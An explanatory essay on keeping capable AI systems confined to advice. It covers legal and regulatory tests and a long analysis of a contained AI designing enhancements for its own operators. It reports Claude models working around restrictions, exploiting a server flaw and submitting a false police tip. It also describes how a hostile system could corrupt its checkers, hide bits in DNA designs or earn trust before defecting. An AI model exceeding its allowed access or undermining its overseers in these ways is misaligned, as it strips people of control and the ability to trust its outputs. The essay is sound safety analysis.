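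*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Such a guardrail would help, but a company with a very capable agent might not wait for an equally capable predictor. The original design also called for training the predictor from scratch, using methods that nobody had tried at the scale of the leading models as of early 2025.

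Bengio and colleagues would let the code surrounding the predictor search databases and use other tools, as long as people can read the rules it follows. They accept that this may make the complete system an agent even though the predictor isn't one. LawZero says it is currently researching agentic extensions, and Bengio told Wiblin that he could have explained better how the idea relates to agency. An agent with written goals is easier to inspect than one with hidden goals, but it does more than give advice.

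### How experiments could test the design

The 2026 paper reports no experiments, but Bengio and colleagues suggest several for future work. Researchers could train an existing language model further on relabelled data, then measure whether it becomes safer and more accurate. They could also check whether a system distinguishes "this drug causes rashes" from "a doctor wrote that this drug causes rashes", and whether its answers stay the same when someone translates or rephrases the question. Using an existing model would test the design only partially, because the model has already learned to imitate people. To avoid this, the full design starts from a random network.

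To test the safety bound, researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with nearly the same loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it. If one predictor in 10,000 were dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 90% of the time.

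## How do developers and laws separate advice from action today?

Scientist AI is still a design, while companies widely deploy the leading models of late 2026 as agents that write and run code, browse websites, fill in forms and send messages, often with nobody approving each step. The same models can also answer questions in a chat window, so limiting a model to advice is a choice that someone makes for a particular setting, such as a laboratory test, a bank or a clinic. Whoever makes that choice has to decide what counts as advice there.

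### Taking away the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

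Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form to say that it might have information. Anthropic told the police on October 7. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

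If Claude had only shown the same words to a researcher, they would have been advice, because the researcher could have chosen not to act on them. They became an action because Claude sent them over an open connection. For the police, the tip was still advice, and they never used it. The same output can therefore be an action for the people who run a system and advice for the people who receive it.

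Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company said it was changing its training to make this less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the cut-off will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents.

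The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made a similar change when it stopped providing internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test from before this change, in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations.

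Both organizations applied the wiring test. A model with no connection can't submit a form, so they didn't have to settle why the model misbehaved or rely on someone noticing in time. But without a connection, evaluators learn less about how a model behaves on real websites. Anthropic's suspension covers only its own evaluations, and customers can still connect their agents to the web. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but also that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

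Cutting a system's internet connection still works well when the system is more capable than its users, because it doesn't depend on anyone outwitting the system. But the system could still act through people. Anthropic lists steering a human coworker and coaching a human proxy among the ways agents can fail, and an agent could do either without the internet.

### A credit score that decides

The German company SCHUFA sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. The company gave her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

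That is the natural defense for any adviser, and it mattered because European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. If SCHUFA only gave advice, it had made no such decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected the defense in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) after considering three conditions. First, it held that the term "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a credit score. Second, nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. Third, on the effects, the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself the decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets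 credit.

The judges also reasoned that if only the bank counted as making a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA. She could have demanded one from the bank, but banks generally don't know how SCHUFA arrives at a score. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the company that has the information. It also prohibits such scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents.

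This applies the last-decision test to the banks' actual practice rather than their stated procedures. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, any human involvement at the banks made no difference because the banks followed the scores for almost all credit decisions. Sotala's adviser that is officially confined but effectively in control would fail the test for the same reason.

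Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. That description covers how often banks followed the scores, which is an imperfect sign of who decided. Suppose a bank receives 200 low scores in a month and refuses 196 of the applicants. Its staff may have looked only at the scores, or they may have studied every file and agreed with 196 of the scores. The bank could find out by slipping in scores it knows are wrong, as a hospital could test its staff with faulty plans. For containment, it is probably better to err as the CJEU did and treat an adviser that people almost always follow as if it decides.

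The principle that calling an output "preparatory" doesn't make it harmless carries over well to capable AI systems. The method of proof is harder to apply because it needs many similar decisions, and a laboratory that asks a system for one new drug has no refusal rate to examine. The ruling also covers only decisions about individual people, so a recipe for a drug would fall outside it. Finally, the court assumed that whoever produces a score can explain it. SCHUFA could do this, but the developer of a large neural network may not be able to.

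### Advice that a clinician can check

In the United States, some medical software is not regulated as a medical device if clinicians can check its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29 to replace a version from three weeks earlier. The guidance is not binding, but the four conditions it interprets come from a law that Congress passed in 2016.

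Two of the conditions limit the data. The software may use medical information such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline, but may not analyze medical images or continuous signals such as a heart trace. It must also support a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it, so software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

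To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how they developed it, whose data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out anything missing or unexpected in a patient's record.

The clinician needs enough time as well as enough information. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does regulate the same software if it predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. The agency's reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which it thinks urgency makes worse. This bias can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the software raised no alarm. Covington's *5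 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't said which decisions count as time-critical.

The FDA is more flexible about how many options the software offers. It generally expects a list, and treats a single specific instruction as directing the clinician. But if only one option is clinically appropriate, it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules just because the software recommends only that one. This makes sense, because adding two unsuitable antibiotics to a list wouldn't give a doctor more real choice.

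This is the checking test. It has an advantage over a simple ban because software that fails it can still reach hospitals as a medical device under FDA oversight, though the agency may have to clear or approve it first. A laboratory could adopt the same policy for a contained system by sending any design that its own staff can't evaluate to outside reviewers.

The condition is weak because it concerns only what clinicians *could* review. A hospital might buy software with excellent explanations that nobody on a busy ward opens. The CJEU's approach would cover this case because it depends on what people do with the advice. But it would not cover a clinician who could never have understood the advice and happened to reject it, so neither approach can replace the other.

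Much of what the FDA wants developers to disclose is about the software's general record. A doctor who knows that a program did well in a study of similar patients has good reason to trust it on average, but may still be unable to tell whether it is right about a particular patient. A good record in studies is often enough for ordinary software, but not for a system that might behave well only during tests.

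The FDA's condition is hardest to apply to a system more capable than its users, because the agency expects a recommendation to rest on information that the clinician can understand. If no pharmacologist can understand the real basis for recommending a new drug, the system cannot give an explanation that meets this standard, though it may be able to give one that convinces pharmacologists.

### From approving every prescription to checking a few

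A regulator can also let a system move from advising to acting as it builds up a record. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, by Becker's Hospital Review (2026), describes a pilot that began on October 5 and lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made through the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

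By the last-decision test, the AI gives advice for the first 100 patients and acts starting with the 101st, even if its software stays the same. From then on, a patient can start a treatment before any physician has seen the prescription. A physician who later finds a mistake can still call the patient back or prevent similar mistakes.

A hundred good prescriptions don't show that an AI is free of rare, serious mistakes. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, the chance of at least one such mistake would be about 10% among the first 100 patients and about 39% among the first 500. If a physician later checked 20 of every 200 prescriptions, each bad prescription would have a one-in-ten chance of being checked.

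For acne this may well be acceptable. The list of treatments is short and people approved it in advance, as with the low-bandwidth oracle. Most problems with skin treatments are mild, and patients can stop using them. Checking every prescription forever would also take time physicians could spend on sicker people.

The same schedule would be risky for a system that could tell how closely people were watching it. The liars in Alex's chess game mostly gave good advice until he trusted them, and a schedule that relaxes after a known number of good answers rewards the same behavior. Operators could make the schedule harder to exploit by always requiring approval for a random share of outputs, without letting the system know which ones. That would not be enough if a single failure could be catastrophic, because gradual trust depends on surviving the early mistakes. Operators also learn little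 about a new kind of design from 100 sound designs of another kind.

### Human control of military AI

The rule for military AI is much vaguer. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

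US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's account does include the general principle of human control, but the evidence for the commitment about military decisions is Bessent's statement.

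Both phrases suggest the last-decision test but don't state it. An officer who studies a target for an hour is involved in the decision to strike it, but arguably so is an officer who has four seconds to cancel the strike, or one who switched the system on a month ago. A written agreement could have specified which decisions need a person's approval and how much time and information that person must have. There is no such agreement, so neither government can cite a specific term that the other has broken.

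Even a precise text would be hard to enforce. The CJEU could rely on a finding about how banks treated low scores, but armies have little reason to tell their rivals how often officers overrule a computer. A government that gives its officers an hour may also fear losing to one that gives them four seconds. The United States and China do have a forum for working on this. After an earlier summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a line of communication for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* by Axios (2026).

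Of these rules, the requirement for human involvement applies least well to containment. It requires a person to be present but not to understand what they are approving, and presence alone achieves less as systems become more capable.

### One recipe under five rules

The pharmacologist in the first section has until evening to review a recipe with four hundred unfamiliar steps. When they press "approve", a machine will start making the drug. Each of these five rules can be applied to this case by analogy, though none was written for it.

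| Rule | Test | Is the recipe still advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internet cut-off | Wiring | No, until the laboratory cuts the cable to the machine |
| The SCHUFA ruling | Last decision, judged by practice | No, if the laboratory makes almost everything the system recommends |
| The FDA's guidance | Checking | No, because nobody can review the basis by the evening |
| Utah's pilot | Last decision, relaxed in stages | Yes, as long as someone approves each recipe before the machine starts |
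| Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks | Last decision, loosely stated | Yes, if pressing a button counts as being involved |

Retraining the system would not change any of these answers, even if the new training rewarded it for getting recipes approved and so made the pharmacologist's approval much less reliable.

None of the five rules uses the selection test. The omission matters little for a credit-scoring system, which can't tailor its wording to win a loan officer's approval, but it matters much more for a system that writes long answers and understands its readers better than they understand it.

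The FDA's guidance comes closest to filling this gap because it already recommends that developers describe how they built their software and what data they used. Regulators could also ask what the training rewarded. For example, one program might have been rewarded for diagnoses that later tests confirmed, and another for suggestions that doctors accepted. Both might do equally well in a clinical study, but a doctor would have good reason to check the second more carefully.

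## What if the advice is a design for enhancing the operators?

Companies, courts and regulators now apply rules based on the assumption that using a system's advice doesn't change the people who check it. A doctor who rejects a program's diagnosis can judge the next one with the same training and caution. The assumption fails if the pharmacologist asks the contained system how to make the laboratory's staff more intelligent, and the staff then use the answer on themselves.

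An enhancement is a drug, implant, genetic change, training method or built-in software aid that raises a person's mental abilities. Erler and Müller (2023), in *AI as IA*, distinguish enhancements from mere tools. A calculator, for example, does people's multiplication for them without making them better at it. An operator who doubts a calculator can put it down and work out the answer by hand, but has to examine a doubtful enhancement with the mind it has changed.

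Few people have written about a contained AI that enhances its own operators. Writers on containment mostly discuss cures, blueprints and code, and most work on enhancement assumes that people will design it. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a call for researchers and funders by Yudkowsky and Soares, notes that there is little direct discussion of even that technical challenge. The 2001 story about a boxed AI that only ever helps its visitors touches on the case in passing. After its release, the AI's assets include a squad of helpers with heavily rebuilt brains.

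Anyone assessing the case therefore has to piece it together. The arguments credited to a writer below were usually made about enhancements that people design, and the rest are reconstructions.

### Smarter people as a response to AI

In 1993 Vinge proposed "intelligence amplification" as another route to superhuman intelligence. He counted ordinary technology as amplification, and thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He expected amplification to be a much easier route than AI, because building on a human mind avoids the hardest problems in creating one.

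Connecting computers to brains looked harder to Vinge. A link carrying 100 bits per second seemed feasible to him, and would greatly help people after a stroke. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes very precisely. To give a brain entirely new pathways, they might have to install the connections in a developing embryo, which Vinge suggested trying in animals.

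Vinge had hoped to conclude that amplification was clearly safer than AI, since people would take part in it themselves, but he couldn't. He thought amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite" with competitive instincts left over from evolution, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign. He also dismissed confinement in the same essay, and the amplification projects he listed were for human researchers, not a confined machine.

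Recent advocates see enhancement mainly as a way to solve the alignment problem, which is how to build a very capable AI whose goals are compatible with human ones. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers who think they have a solution are not yet good at telling whether they do. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to turn lead into gold. People a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice when they were rationalizing and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They would also start out with human emotions and motives, unlike an AI.

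In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025), an advocate who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), adds the reversal test, an argument that goes back to a paper by Bostrom. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest, so a higher level would probably be safer. tsvibt also argues that intelligence matters most for problems that people get only one chance to solve, because they can't learn from a failure that kills them.

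Others doubt that intelligence is what is missing. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), tsvibt collects arguments against enhancement, not all of which tsvibt accepts. One is that raising IQ might make people more capable but no wiser, like a three-year-old given an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. A commenter added that millions of people already have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them are trying to reduce the risk from AI. This point seems less relevant to operators, who already have the job. But the worry about wisdom applies to them directly, since much of their job is knowing when to leave a design alone.

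The reversal test gives little support to an enhancement that a contained system has designed. It compares more intelligence with less, regardless of who supplies the increase. A laboratory that accepts the system's design also accepts any other effects the design has on its staff.

### Why operators might want the system's design

The case for accepting such a design is that containment works badly when a system is more capable than the people who check it. Enhanced operators might be able to follow the four-hundred-step recipe that nobody in the laboratory can follow now. They would catch more harmful designs and could safely use more of the good ones. They might also judge their own limits better, and so know to refuse designs that were still beyond them.

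The laboratory could proceed in stages. Its staff would begin with an enhancement small and simple enough to check. Once enhanced, they could check a slightly more ambitious one, and so on. The weakness is that every stage has to be sound, because staff whose judgment was corrupted at one stage would be checking the next. If each stage independently has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that ten stages are all sound is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

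A very capable system might also design enhancements that people can't. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, tsvibt doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would greatly improve anyone's ability to solve hard problems, because nobody knows how to write software that processes signals in a way useful to a brain. A contained system might work out how. But operators who couldn't have written the software would probably also struggle to check it. They could measure whether it improved their memory, but it would be much harder to confirm that it did nothing else.

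Yudkowsky and Soares don't recommend asking a contained system for such a design. They allow that "carefully targeted biotech-focused AI" might speed up research on enhancement. But they want the companies developing the most advanced AI to shut down first, and they expect enhanced researchers to need years or decades to solve the alignment problem. They also think people can't check whether an AI's own alignment proposal is safe. If they are right, people should be very careful about letting the same AI redesign the people who judge its proposals.

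### How a design could corrupt its own checkers

One argument against the enhancement is that its design reaches the operators through the same channel as every other answer, and they have to approve it before they are enhanced. Alice, who already builds devices she doesn't understand, would be putting one in her own head. Operators who are less able to check the system's designs have more need of the enhancement, but they are also less able to tell whether it is safe.

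If the operators use the design, it alters the judgment they would need to discover its flaws. An engineer can still recognize a crack when the alloy she chose turns brittle, but an operator whose judgment has worsened may not notice, especially if her other abilities have improved. Suppose a drug lets her keep twice as many chemical structures in mind but also makes her more easily convinced by a confident explanation. She does better on every memory test, feels sharper, and approves more of the system's designs. She can plausibly attribute the extra approvals to now understanding the designs.

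This could happen even if the system isn't hostile. tsvibt discusses Algernon's law, named after the mouse in *Flowers for Algernon*. If evolution could easily have made a change that increased human intelligence but didn't, the change probably had some disadvantage. Some of these disadvantages, such as needing more food, no longer matter much. Others, such as a tendency to become obsessed with one idea, might matter a great deal to a laboratory, and the operators might not know which kind they were accepting.

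Training could also unintentionally favor designs that corrupt the operators. If developers reward a system over many months for answers that its operators approve, an enhancement that makes the operators less critical will earn more reward than one that makes them more critical. BoMAI, the system sealed in a room with its operator, would gain nothing from a drug or implant made after the door opened, because its rewards would already have ended. But the operator could read about a training method on the screen and practice it in the room while still giving rewards.

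The effects of an enhancement can also be slow or impossible to reverse. Beren (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, points out that developers can pause an AI, return it to an earlier version, copy it, experiment on the copies and monitor some of its reasoning. They can do nothing comparable with a human brain. If a laboratory discovers that its operators' judgment began to slip two months ago, it can't return them to their earlier state.

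Beren concluded that people enhanced through genetic selection and editing would be harder to align than AI. Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic because they expect modestly enhanced people to have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. That expectation is reasonable if people make small changes that they understand. If an AI designed the change, the operators would have to check, among other things, whether it would alter their emotions.

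Adding more enhanced operators might not help either. tsvibt warns that an early group of enhanced people could come to make the same mistakes and stop correcting one another, while everyone else trusted them too much. Ten operators who took the same drug from one system could share its flaw even if they had never met.

An implant that runs the system's software raises a further problem because it is a permanent channel into the operator's brain. Suppose the software decides which of her memories to bring to mind as she reads a proposal. She approved the implant once, as advice, but the software then makes thousands of choices a day that take effect without any further decision by her, so those outputs are actions. Even at Vinge's 100 bits per second, the software could send her brain about 3 billion bits in a year. If the implant accepted updates from the contained system, the system could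 keep changing what the implant sent.

### What brain implants can do now

Nobody can yet build an implant like that, but AI already helps connect brains with machines. Erler and Müller describe brain-computer interfaces that record brain activity and use AI algorithms to interpret it. In studies, people with paralysis have used such interfaces to control tablets, wheelchairs and artificial limbs. Interfaces that also send signals back into the brain were still in development when Erler and Müller wrote. They warn that someone might hijack an interface, and that a company might program an AI adviser to steer users toward its own interests.

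These devices restore lost abilities but don't make anyone a better judge of drug designs. According to tsvibt, current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, while a major improvement in problem-solving would probably take more than a million, and today's electrodes kill more neurons than they record.

The researcher Carl Shulman (2023) also doubts that interfaces would greatly enhance adults. He thinks people are limited more by how fast they think than by how fast they can communicate, and that much of the variation in ability arises while the brain is first developing. But he thinks interfaces might change people's motives in important ways. An implant could then change what operators want without helping them understand much more, which would be bad for containment.

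### Would enhancement release the system?

Operators can use most kinds of enhancement without lifting any restriction on the system. Release in the wide sense depends on whether the system gains effective influence, so whether using an enhancement counts as release depends on what it does to the people who use it.

| Enhancement | What can the operators undo? | Release in the narrow sense? | Release in the wide sense? |
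|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | They can stop taking it, but it may have lasting effects | Only if a rule forbade using the system's compounds | Yes, if it makes them worse at judging later advice |
| Genetic change | Very little | Only if a rule forbade making it | Yes, and probably for life, if it corrupts their judgment |
| Training method | They can stop practicing, though habits may remain | No, if they were allowed to read the answer | Yes, if it teaches them to trust the system too readily |
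| Built-in software aid | They can switch it off if they still notice its influence | Only if a rule forbade running the system's code | Yes, if it decides what they notice |
| Implant | They may need surgery to remove it | Yes, if they knowingly connect it to the system against its restrictions | Yes, for as long as it steers their decisions |

A sound enhancement also gives the system influence over its operators, but it leaves them with more control. Similarly, a town that evacuates when a flood model predicts high water is influenced by the model but gains control. A corrupted enhancement takes control away from the operators more thoroughly than a faulty drug for patients would, because it affects every later decision about the system, including whether to switch it off.

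The genetic case also depends on whose genes are edited. tsvibt thinks that editing the brain cells of adults would have much weaker effects than editing embryos, because many of the relevant genes are active only early in life. But editing an embryo produces a possible future operator and doesn't enhance the present ones.

### An invented example

In an invented laboratory, the operators catch 60% of the harmful designs that their system submits. The system offers them an enhancement. If it is sound, they will catch 90%, and if it is corrupted, they will catch only 20%. Let *p* be the chance that it is corrupted. On average they will then catch

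0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p* = 0.9 − 0.7*p*.

This is higher than 60% as long as *p* is below 3/7, or about 43%. A director who puts the chance of corruption at 10% would expect the enhanced operators to catch 83% of harmful designs, and would probably accept the enhancement.

A hostile system would cause both a corrupted enhancement and harmful advice later on, so it is a mistake to treat the two as unrelated. An honest system would offer a sound enhancement and then submit few harmful designs, all by accident, while a hostile one would offer a corrupted enhancement and then submit many. The operators would therefore be best at detecting harmful designs when there were few to detect. Against a hostile system, their detection rate falls from 60% to 20%, and their good results with an honest one would not make up for that.

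Suppose the honest system would submit two harmful designs over the next few years and the hostile one 20, and the director thinks there is a 10% chance that the system is hostile. Without the enhancement, the operators would miss an average of

0.4 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20) = 1.52

harmful designs. With it, they would miss

0.1 × (0.9 × 2) + 0.8 × (0.1 × 20) = 1.78.

The enhancement makes the outcome worse, even though the chance of corruption is far below 43%. With these numbers, the enhancement reduces the average number of missed designs only if the chance that the system is hostile is below about 7%. The limit would be 43% if a hostile system submitted only as many harmful designs as an honest one. If the hostile system's designs were also ten times as harmful as the honest system's mistakes, the limit would fall below 1%.

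The operators also become less likely to find out that the system is hostile. They might stop using it after catching a single deliberate flaw. If they have a 60% chance of catching each flaw, independently of the others, they have about a 1% chance of missing all of the first five. If the chance of catching each flaw is 20%, the chance of missing all five is about 33%.

The example includes only one benefit of more intelligent staff, better checking, and other benefits might justify some extra risk. It also assumes that a hostile system would corrupt the enhancement at the first opportunity. A patient system might offer a sound enhancement first and corrupt a later one, once the operators trusted it enough to accept another, much as the liars in Alex's chess game began with good moves.

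### Why short answers don't solve the problem

A design for an enhancement is usually far too long for a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only among answers that people have approved. Each base in a DNA sequence is one of four, so it carries two bits, and a sequence of 1,000 bases carries 2,000 bits. There are 2^2,000 such sequences, or roughly 10^602, which is too many for the operators to review in advance.

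Restricting the sequence still leaves the system many choices. Suppose the sequence codes for a protein, a chain of units that come in 20 kinds. Several DNA spellings can stand for the same unit, so the operators could require a standard spelling for each to prevent the system from hiding a message in the spelling. But 1,000 bases code for about 333 units, and the choice of units can still carry more than 1,400 bits.

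They might instead let the system choose only among 500 genetic variants that human researchers have already linked to intelligence. The system would still decide whether to include each one, which takes 500 bits. The researchers may know roughly what each variant does on average, but they can't have tested more than a tiny fraction of the combinations.

Restricted answers are more useful if people design the enhancement themselves. A low-bandwidth oracle could choose among designs that people have reviewed, and a counterfactual oracle could forecast how well a given design would improve memory.

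### Testing the safeguards

One safeguard is to keep unenhanced reviewers in charge. In the invented laboratory, the director could require both an unenhanced and an enhanced reviewer to approve every design. Detection can't fall below 60% as long as the unenhanced reviewer works independently. If the two also make unrelated mistakes, together they catch 96% of harmful designs after a sound enhancement and 68% after a corrupted one. With the same 10% chance of a hostile system, the average number of missed designs falls from 1.52 to about 0.71.

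This makes the enhancement worth having as an extra check, but it gives up much of the original benefit. The enhancement was supposed to let the laboratory use designs that unenhanced reviewers reject because they don't understand them, and the laboratory still can't use those designs. The unenhanced reviewers will also be tempted to defer to their more intelligent colleagues, who may be sincere and persuasive but wrong. If they always defer, detection falls back to 20% after a corrupted enhancement.

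The laboratory could also limit itself to reversible steps. For example, one operator might take a drug that leaves the body within a day, in a 30-day trial. Unenhanced colleagues should decide whether to continue, because the drug might make the operator unwilling to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise want any enhancement to be gradual, with people who are already visibly altruistic and institutions that give them good incentives.

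Stopping a drug doesn't undo the decisions someone made while taking it. The operator should therefore not approve anything irreversible during the trial, such as releasing another drug to patients. A damaging effect might also appear only after years of small steps, each of which looked reversible at the time.

Independent trials can test whether an enhancement works before any operator uses it. Another laboratory could ask volunteers who will never operate the system to review 50 deliberately flawed designs before, during and after the enhancement. If their detection rate fell from 60% to 20%, they would catch about ten flaws instead of 30, a drop the researchers would easily notice. Some volunteers should receive a fake treatment for comparison. Erler and Müller point out that people wearing an attention-monitoring headset might concentrate better just because they know someone is watching,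 even if its readings are inaccurate.

Such a trial could still miss a narrow effect. The enhancement might make people better at finding most flaws but blind to one unusual kind, which only the contained system knows how to use. Researchers can only plant flaws they know about, so the volunteers might catch 45 of the 50 and seem improved. The system might also tailor a design to a particular operator's genes, and a trial on other people would then reveal little. Requiring the same design for everyone would prevent such tailoring, but it would also make the operators more likely to share a weakness.

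Another rule would be to accept only designs made from parts that people understand. MIRI (2017), the research organization formerly called the Singularity Institute, proposed a similar rule for advanced AI systems. Under that rule, developers should change a system only if they could still explain what each part does and why the parts are safe together. Applied to enhancement, the rule would favor a training method built from familiar exercises over an implant with software that nobody understands.

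The rule is harder to apply to a brain than to a computer program. Pharmacologists may understand two drugs separately but not what they do together over ten years, and the brain itself is poorly understood. If people understood all the parts and how they interact, they could often design the enhancement without the system. The rule still allows combinations that are hard to find but easy to check, though it is unclear how many of those would make someone much more intelligent.

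The invented example also suggests getting the enhancement from someone other than the adviser. If corruption in the enhancement is unrelated to whether the adviser is hostile, the operators will catch, on average, a fraction 0.9 − 0.7*p* of harmful designs even from a hostile adviser, and the 43% limit then applies after all. A second copy of the contained system could not meet this condition, but human designers could if they didn't depend on that system, and perhaps a narrow biological AI could if it shared no training or staff with it.

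Independent human designers would probably take much longer. Beren expects the technology for large-scale genetic enhancement to take 15 to 30 years, plus another 20 for the children to grow up and more years for them to solve anything. A participant in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* thought that $200 million to $1 billion might produce a strong genetic method within five to ten years, but those children would also have to grow up. A laboratory that feared its competitors would find it hard to wait that long if its contained system were offering a design immediately.
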